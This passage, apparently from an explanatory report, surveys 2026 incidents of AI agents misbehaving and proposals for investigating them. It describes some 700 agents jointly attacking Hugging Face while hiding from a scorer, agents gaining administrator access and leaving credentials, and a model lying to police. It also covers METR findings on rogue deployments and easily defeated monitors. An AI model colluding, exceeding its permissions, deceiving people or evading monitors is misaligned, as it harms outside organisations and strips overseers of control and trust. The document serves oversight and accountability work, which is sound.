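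The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, had doubted that large numbers of AI agents could keep up a conspiracy, because one informer would be enough to end it. He said the attack had proved him wrong. He pointed out that agents with the same underlying model and similar instructions are likely to make the same choices. Seven hundred agents joining an attack is therefore much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be. But this similarity also means that a company can't count on one of its agents to object when the others go wrong.

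Cotra is persuasive about the direction of change. Her 50% figure is much harder to assess, because nobody can measure how far a reward hack is from a takeover, and the remaining steps may be harder than the ones already taken. The July agents had a shared server, impossible tasks and no active monitor. Her scenario requires agents to hide from people over a long period, which the July agents didn't try to do.

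### METR's risk report

METR had examined the first step of that scenario months before the attack. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, covers February and March 2026 and draws on internal models and confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A rogue deployment is an operation that AI agents run inside a company without its permission, for example to acquire more computing power.

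80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) summarizes the conclusion that models had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments" at all four companies. David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses, found overly broad permissions, computing jobs that nobody monitored and monitors that were easy to defeat. But he found that the models were very bad at key parts of the process, so they could not yet do meaningful damage.

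The July attack confirmed the concern about opportunity. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access and left credentials that agents in another test picked up six days later. The attack also made the reassurance about ability seem outdated, because agents working together could achieve what one agent probably could not. Still, Cotra described a lasting, hidden deployment as a future danger, not something these agents had achieved.

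### Why counts don't rank the companies

OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, while Google and Meta had each confirmed one. These counts depend on which records each company chooses to search, what it looks for and which findings it publishes, so they don't show that OpenAI's models misbehave 19 times as often.

Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents. One searches all its records and publishes 18 of the incidents. The other searches a tenth of its records, finds two and confirms one after a reporter calls. The more careful company then appears to have had 18 times as many incidents as the other.

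Five of the ten cases in the table came to light through Anthropic's search of its own transcripts in July 2026. The search found three of Anthropic's break-ins and led, through Irregular, to the discovery of Meta's and Google's. If Anthropic hadn't looked, the public might still not know about any of them. The search missed Anthropic's fourth break-in, from January.

What a company counts as one incident also matters. Anthropic counts four runs by Opus 4.7 against the same business as one. The Hugging Face attack is one incident with about 700 participants, and Irregular regards the break-ins at several AI companies as a single issue.

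METR (2026) offers a more informative measure that rates incidents on two scales: how far an agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope, and what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence. The Hugging Face attack would score high on both, though the agents were hiding from a scorer. Opus 4.7 went far beyond its scope but hid nothing. The Philadelphia tip would probably score low on both, because the model lied to the police without trying to conceal its conduct.

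Outsiders can also look for incidents. In April, before most of these cases, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) proposed using public sources to detect scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It argued that laboratory tests can't reveal a loss of control as it happens and may produce behavior that doesn't occur in real use. Transluce's search of public web records shows how much this approach can find.

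Public records are also biased. They overrepresent careless agents that use open services, and they make a company easier to identify if its agents leave recognizable names. Nobody outside OpenAI could have found the July 19 breach of its internal systems by searching them. Public searches can turn up incidents missing from a company's list, but they can't be relied on to find them all.

### METR's proposal for independent investigations

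On July 28, a week after OpenAI's first statement, METR published a proposal for independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them thoroughly.

The Decoder describes two sets of questions. The first covers what happened: which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse under other conditions. The second covers causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the company's planned fixes would work.

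To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behavior. It also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behavior disappears. This could show its cause, which a transcript alone can't. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts.

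The August investigation at OpenAI was closer to one of these early inquiries, while METR's later agreement with Anthropic allows more. For a full investigation, companies would also need to preserve a misbehaving model in a form investigators can use.

The proposal would be most useful where there is the least public evidence. Investigators with Gemini's transcripts and the ability to rerun the model could check whether it really mistook three companies for practice targets. But a company that has decided, as Google did, that an episode was not misalignment is unlikely to invite investigators. Whether to investigate should therefore depend on what happened to outsiders, such as a break-in at another organization, rather than on the developer's opinion of its model.

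METR was asking companies to volunteer. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that everyone they knew of who had examined the Hugging Face attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in groups like METR. Such a body could investigate a company that refused to cooperate, but it would still have to learn that an incident had happened.
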